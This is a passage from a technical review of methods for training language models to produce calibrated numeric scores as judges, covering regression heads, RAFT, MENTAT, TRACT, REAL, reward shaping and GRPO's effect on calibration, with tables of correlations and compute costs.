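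RELISH trained 3.4 million parameters on the 8B models and 3.7 million on the two larger ones. RAFT, which here used LoRA adapters instead of changing all the weights, trained 21 to 22 million on the 8B models, 117 million on Gemma 3 27B and 134 million on Qwen 3 32B. RAFT also took 18 times as long as RELISH to train on one similarity dataset and 49 times as long on English–Chinese translation. Some of that extra time is avoidable on short scales, because a single pass gives the probabilities of all one-token scores.

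The comparison somewhat favours RELISH, which used Huber loss and standardised labels while RAFT used neither. On the five datasets other than code, the correlations were 0.715 for RAFT, 0.742 for RELISH with squared-error loss and 0.763 for RELISH with Huber loss, so nearly half of the gain in correlation came from the change of loss. That change hardly affected RELISH's error, which was 13.5% with squared-error loss and 13.3% with Huber loss, against 16.6% for RAFT.

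Even a strong head should produce a narrow spread of scores on a hard task. RELISH's best correlation on English–Chinese translation was 0.567. Calibrated scores with that correlation have 57% of the human grades' spread, so the head hasn't necessarily failed if its scores don't fill the scale from 0 to 100.

### When a head learns nothing

NeoBERT, a 250-million-parameter model with a linear head, failed on Tchuindjo and Khattab's task of locating the first error in a mathematical solution. It was trained on at most 500 labelled solutions, and its predictions collapsed towards the average. In the run that the paper plots, its concordance correlation was 0.01, whereas GPT-5 reached 0.69 with a detailed prompt and no training on the task.

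Tchuindjo and Khattab say the network "hacked" the loss by avoiding risky predictions. Predicting a constant does minimize squared error when a network has found nothing useful in the text. But their loss also rewarded concordance correlation, which is 0 for a constant, and the network collapsed anyway. So changing the loss is unlikely to be enough when the network can't do the task.

GPT-5's answers had the opposite weakness. They tracked the correct values but were coarse, with 649 of 750 ending in .0 or .5 even though the correct values were spread fairly evenly between whole numbers.

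MENTAT uses a language model for the reasoning and a small neural network for the final score. The language model grades some training examples, studies a large batch of its worst errors and rewrites its own prompt. It does this three times, and MENTAT keeps the prompt with the lowest error on separate examples. The model then scores each text three times. A network with one hidden layer of eight units takes the three sorted scores, along with their average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum, and outputs the final score.

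The table shows concordance correlations on the paper's three tasks. The second task is to judge how much better one answer to a question is than another, on a scale from −2 to 2. The middle columns are for detailed prompts written by people.

| Task | NeoBERT, 100 labels | NeoBERT, 500 labels | GPT-4.1, prompt | GPT-5, prompt | MENTAT with GPT-4.1, 500 labels | MENTAT with GPT-5, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
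| Locating errors | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Comparing answers | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Grading essays | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

Each part of MENTAT helped GPT-5 locate errors. With 500 labels, the new prompt alone reached 0.72, averaging three answers raised this to 0.75, and the network raised it to 0.78. When GPT-4.1 compared answers, the network mainly corrected the scale of the scores. It reduced squared error from 1.48 to 0.80 times the variance of the grades but raised concordance only from 0.51 to 0.52.

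A linear correction to the averaged answers could have done about as well there, though the paper doesn't include this comparison. The ordinary correlation $r$ is never lower than the concordance correlation, so it was at least 0.51 for the averaged answers. The best linear correction leaves a squared error of $1 - r^2$ times the variance, or at most 0.74 times the variance here. By the same calculation, GPT-4.1's answers to the original detailed prompt could have reached 0.78 times the variance without a new prompt or a network. These figures assume the best possible line, and one fitted to a few hundred labels would do slightly worse.

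### When a head is worth training

With fewer than about 250 labels, a regression head is usually a bad choice. NeoBERT did poorly on all three tasks with 100 labels. When Su and Lease trained on subsets of two datasets, RAFT had the best correlations with 64 to 256 examples. RELISH overtook it at 512 examples on sentence similarity and at 1,024 on English–Chinese translation. A user with so few labels who can't fine-tune the model should correct its written or expected scores rather than train a head.

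With several hundred to a few thousand labels, whether a trained model can match a prompted one depends on the difficulty of the task. NeoBERT needed only 500 labeled essays to match GPT-4.1's concordance correlation. For comparing answers, its correlation was only 0.10 with 500 labels but 0.66 with 1,500, higher than any prompted model or version of MENTAT in the table. A developer can check whether more labels would help by training on half of the existing labels and then on all of them. If the held-out error is clearly lower with the full set, it is worth collecting more.

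With thousands of labels and a task that mostly requires careful reading, regression heads and RAFT both do well, so the choice can depend on practical considerations. RAFT suits a short scale with one token per score. On a scale from 0 to 100, a head is more suitable because calculating the probabilities of many possible scores takes a lot of compute. Heads also need less memory when several graders share one frozen model, since each grader adds only a few million weights.

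The regression head is trained on the reference judge's scale, so a fair comparison with a prompted model needs at least a linear correction of the prompted scores, fitted to the same labels. Both methods should also beat a baseline that always predicts the average training grade.

Tasks that require several steps of reasoning are hardest for a regression head, because it must produce a number without writing out the steps. The failure on mathematical errors suggests this is a problem, but it came from a small model with 500 labels, and the paper didn't test a head on a large language model. Until someone does, a prompted reasoning model with a correction is the safer choice for such tasks.

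## Training models that reason before they score

On tasks that take several steps of reasoning, a model often needs to write out the steps before it gives a number. This rationale can make the score more accurate, but it also removes most of the model's uncertainty from the token probabilities used to compute the expected score.

### Where the uncertainty goes

Suppose a model grades the same answer three times on a scale from 1 to 5. In its first rationale, it focuses on a factual slip and gives a 2. In the second, it calls the slip minor and gives a 4, and in the third, it overlooks the slip and gives a 5. Each time, the model gives its final score a probability of 0.98 and splits the rest between the neighbouring scores. The expected scores, 2, 4 and 4.98, are almost the same as the written ones and average 3.66.

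The variance of the model's scores has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(s) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\operatorname{Var}(s \mid r)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_r\big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid r]\big)$$

The first part is the spread of the token probabilities after a rationale $r$, about 0.02 here. The second is the disagreement between rationales, about 1.54, which can't be seen from a single run. If the reference grade is 4, scores from single rationales have an average squared error of 1.65, while the average of the three scores has a squared error of 0.12.

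Expected scores therefore help less after a rationale. In *REAL*'s tests, replacing written scores with expected scores raised the average correlation with reference grades from 0.591 to 0.607 for Prometheus 2 and from 0.436 to 0.437 for Qwen3-8B. Averaging over several rationales, as MENTAT does, recovers more of the spread, but each extra rationale requires another full run. The alternative is to train the model so that one rationale is enough.

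### Learning from its own rationales

TRACT, a method from Chiang and colleagues, combines written reasoning with regression-aware fine-tuning. The training data are about 100,000 answers for which GPT-4 wrote both a rationale and a score from 1 to 5. Training has three steps:

1. Train the model on GPT-4's rationales and scores.
2. Have the trained model write its own rationale for each training text. Discard the score it gives and attach GPT-4's original score instead.
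3. Train a fresh copy of the starting model on these new examples.

Both rounds of training use the same loss:

$$\ell = -\log p(r, y \mid x) + \lambda\Big(y - \sum_s s\,p(s \mid x, r)\Big)^2$$

The first term is cross-entropy, which trains the model to write the rationale $r$ and the reference score $y$. The second is RAFT's squared error on the expected score, calculated after the rationale.

The second round is needed because the model has to use its own rationales once it is deployed. After the first round, its scores on the training texts had a root mean squared error of 0.12 points with GPT-4's rationales but 0.63 with its own. After the second round, the error was 0.45 with either the training rationales or newly written ones. The gap after the first round probably arose because GPT-4's scores can be inferred from its rationales, so the model learned to copy those scores instead of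 judging the answer.

In the second round, some rationales support a different score from the one attached to them. If favorable rationales come with a 5 in 60% of cases and a 4 in 40%, the model predicts best by splitting its probability the same way. This should restore some of the lost uncertainty to the token probabilities.

The table shows average correlations with reference scores on four test sets. Feedback Bench has 1,000 answers from the same source as the training data, FLASK has 2,000 answers, and Vicuna Bench and MT Bench have 320 each.

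| Training loss | Rationales in training | Score used | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | Written | 0.488 | 0.567 |
| Cross-entropy | GPT-4's | Written | 0.557 | 0.574 |
| RAFT | None | Expected | 0.623 | 0.642 |
| Combined | GPT-4's | Expected | 0.556 | – |
| Cross-entropy | Model's own | Written | 0.521 | – |
| Cross-entropy | Model's own | Expected | 0.617 | – |
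| Combined (TRACT) | Model's own | Expected | 0.650 | 0.675 |

With cross-entropy and the model's own rationales, the expected score did much better than the written one. Part of this gap is noise from sampling the written scores at a temperature of 1. There would be no such noise if the model were certain of its score after each rationale, so its token probabilities must still have been spread over more than one score.

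The benefit of reasoning was small. RAFT, which scores without a rationale, beat every method except TRACT, and TRACT's average correlation was only about 0.03 higher. Nearly all of that gain came from the two smallest test sets. For Mistral, the correlation on MT Bench rose from 0.483 with RAFT to 0.555 with TRACT, but MT Bench has only 320 answers, so correlations in this range have a standard error of about 0.04. On Feedback Bench, the two methods were practically equal.

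The order of training also mattered. Continuing from the first-round model in step 3, instead of starting over, reduced Mistral's average to 0.515. When the researchers trained with cross-entropy first and then with squared error alone, the rationales degraded. Some ran on without ending, and one gave a "Score 5" halfway through but concluded with a 4.

### Rewarding the whole score distribution

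TRACT trains the model to imitate all of its own rationales, good and bad. Reinforcement learning can instead favour the rationales that lead to accurate scores, but the usual reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. If the reference score is 5, a 4 gets the same reward as a 1. And when every sampled rationale ends in a 5, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from comparing them.

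*REAL* replaces this with a reward based on the token probabilities:

$$R = -(\hat{y} - y)^2 + \lambda \log p(y \mid x, r)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the expected score after the rationale. Two rationales that both end in a 5 may have expected scores of 4.99 and 4.70, and the first now gets a higher reward.

The model's weights affect this reward in two ways, because they determine both which rationale the model writes and which score probabilities follow it. The gradient therefore has two parts:

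$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R\,\nabla\log p(r \mid x) + \nabla R\,\big]$$

The first part trains the reasoning. The model writes 16 rationales for each text, and training makes a rationale more likely if its reward is above the average of the other 15. The second part leaves the rationale as it is and adjusts the score probabilities directly, as RAFT does.

The table gives average correlations on the same four test sets, all with expected scores.

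| Method | Mistral 7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.521 | 0.437 | 0.527 |
| Combined loss, GPT-4's rationales | 0.556 | 0.619 | 0.626 |
| TRACT | 0.632 | 0.631 | – |
| Reinforcement learning, exact match | 0.641 | 0.632 | – |
| REAL | 0.679 | 0.670 | 0.710 |

The paper labels the second row "RAFT", but this version includes rationales, and its Mistral results are identical to those of TRACT's first round. RAFT without rationales scored higher, reaching 0.623 with Mistral in Chiang and colleagues' tests, so REAL's advantage over a model that doesn't reason is about 0.06, not 0.12.

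Most of REAL's improvement over TRACT seems to come from rewarding probabilities instead of written scores. Partial credit for near misses doesn't explain the gains on its own. When the researchers used squared error on the written score as the reward, Mistral's correlation was 0.634, no better than when they rewarded only exact matches. An existing method that rewards the probability of the correct score, and ignores how far off the other scores are, reached 0.663, and REAL with only the squared-error term reached 0.660.

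Averaging ten rationales barely helped REAL, raising Mistral's correlation from 0.679 to 0.681 and lowering its root mean squared error from 0.968 to 0.964. A small gain is expected because the reward's squared-error term penalises disagreement between rationales, much as ConfTuner's loss penalises spread. The size of the gain implies that REAL's scores for the same text typically differ by only about 0.1 points, while their typical error is almost a full point, so agreement between rationales is poor evidence that the score is right.

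### How a reward can push scores to the ends

For texts that a model can't tell apart, an exact-match reward favours the most common grade, just as greedy decoding does. Partial credit for near misses may not change this. *InfluMatch* (2026), which matches influencers to advertising briefs, gives a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0.2 for a score that is off by one. Suppose that 40% of such texts are graded 0, 15% are graded 1, 10% are graded 2, 15% are graded 3 and 20% are graded 4. That rule would still favour a score of 0, although the average grade is 1.6.

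Partial credit can still make training easier. *RadReason* (2025), which evaluates radiology reports, uses a bell-shaped reward because a 0-or-1 reward gives an almost correct score the same zero as a completely wrong one. Not every curved reward acts like squared error, though. In SEE, Zhang and colleagues square the agreement between the model's scores and GPT-5.4's to put more pressure on large disagreements, but squaring has the opposite effect. On their scale from 0 to 9, the first point of average error lowers the reward by 0.21 and the fifth by only 0.11.

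Even a well-chosen reward can produce a polarised distribution if the training algorithm rescales it. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) studies GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO samples several replies to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. The models in the study predicted event probabilities rather than ratings, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome.

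Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and the model samples the predictions 0.7 and 0.9. The 0.9 prediction scores 0.25 higher than the 0.7 prediction if the event happens and 1.10 lower if it doesn't, so 0.7 scores higher on average, as it should. But dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size, so 0.9 scores higher by a fixed amount in 70% of cases and lower by that amount in 30%. Training then favours 0.9, and later even higher predictions.

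In a simulation, GRPO drove every prediction to the lowest or highest allowed value, depending on whether the true probability was below or above 0.5. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene-editing experiments as a percentage from 1 to 99. Calibration error was 0.292 with GRPO and 0.036 without its division by the standard deviation of the rewards, while accuracy was almost the same (67% and 68%). This is direct evidence that a detail of training can cause scores to pile up at both ends.

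REAL also divides by the standard deviation when it trains the reasoning. It updates the score probabilities directly, which may counteract the division's effect, but the paper doesn't test this. A developer who trains a scorer this way can check this by comparing the score distribution with and without the division.

### Rewards for numbers written digit by digit

Reinforcement learning can also help with scores that take several tokens. If the target is 100, then 101 and 200 each have one wrong digit, and a loss computed on each digit separately doesn't measure how much worse 200 is. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the negative squared error of the complete number as the reward.

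Researchers trained small networks on 100 tabular datasets to write numbers as eight binary digits, first with cross-entropy and then with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning reduced the average root mean squared error, in standardised units, from 0.533 to 0.515, compared with 0.556 for an ordinary regression head. The models wrote no rationales, and their targets were not judges' grades. In a separate test with decimal digits, GRPO did worse than the researchers' preferred algorithm, but removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation closed most of the gap.

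The entropy of the networks' outputs fell by more than half. A single sample was usually closer to the target than before, but when the researchers kept the closest of many samples, the original network did better because its numbers covered a wider range. Chen and colleagues describe this as over-sharpening that leaves predictions uncalibrated. Training rewards this narrowing because squared error on sampled numbers also penalises spread. The written number can still be well calibrated.

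### What the results say about calibration

None of these experiments tests whether a reasoning model's ratings are calibrated. TRACT's main results are correlations, and REAL also reports average errors for some comparisons, but neither paper includes reliability curves or score distributions. Bereket and Leskovec plot reliability curves, but only for event probabilities.

A high correlation doesn't show that a model's scores are close to the true values. *REAL* proves that multiplying the best possible scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves their correlation at its maximum. In an extreme case from Chen and colleagues, their model's predictions of computer programs' memory use had a rank correlation of 0.967 with the true values but explained only 8.3% of the variance.

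REAL's lower error probably comes partly from a better scale. With Mistral, the root mean squared error was 1.103 for TRACT and 0.968 for REAL. After the best linear correction, the error would be proportional to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $r$ is the correlation. This quantity is at most 7% higher for TRACT than for REAL on any test set. Correcting TRACT's scores on each set could therefore have reduced its error to about 1.03 or less, closing at least half the gap without reinforcement learning.

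The settings with the highest correlation didn't always have the lowest error. Giving the direct score update its full weight, instead of the 1% the researchers chose, lowered REAL's correlation from 0.679 to 0.667 but reduced its error from 0.968 to 0.935.

### Whether the reasoning is worth its cost

Generating a 200-token rationale takes about 200 more passes through the network, whereas RAFT needs only one pass for a single-digit score. Training also takes a lot of compute. REAL took about 100 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model and 500 for a 32-billion-parameter one. TRACT also took about 100 GPU-hours, on a less powerful GPU and excluding the time to generate the rationales.

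Evidence on untrained judges is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that expected scores were more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured judges' self-consistency rather than their accuracy. Removing the rationale generally made judges less consistent, but strong models such as DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved on the harder set of questions.

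For a filter that scores millions of web pages, a gain of 0.03 to 0.06 in correlation is unlikely to justify writing a rationale for each page. Reasoning makes more sense for a small number of difficult texts, or when people need to read the rationale.

A developer can also limit the reasoning to training. In *Z-Reward* (2026), which scores generated images, a large model reasons about each image and produces a probability for every score. A smaller model then learns to predict those probabilities without writing any reasoning. If the large model wrote several rationales per text and the developer averaged their score distributions, the small model could also learn how scores vary between rationales. For the answer that received a 2, a 4 and a 5, the target would be a probability of about one third on each score, and the small model could then give an expected score of about 3.67 in a single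 pass.
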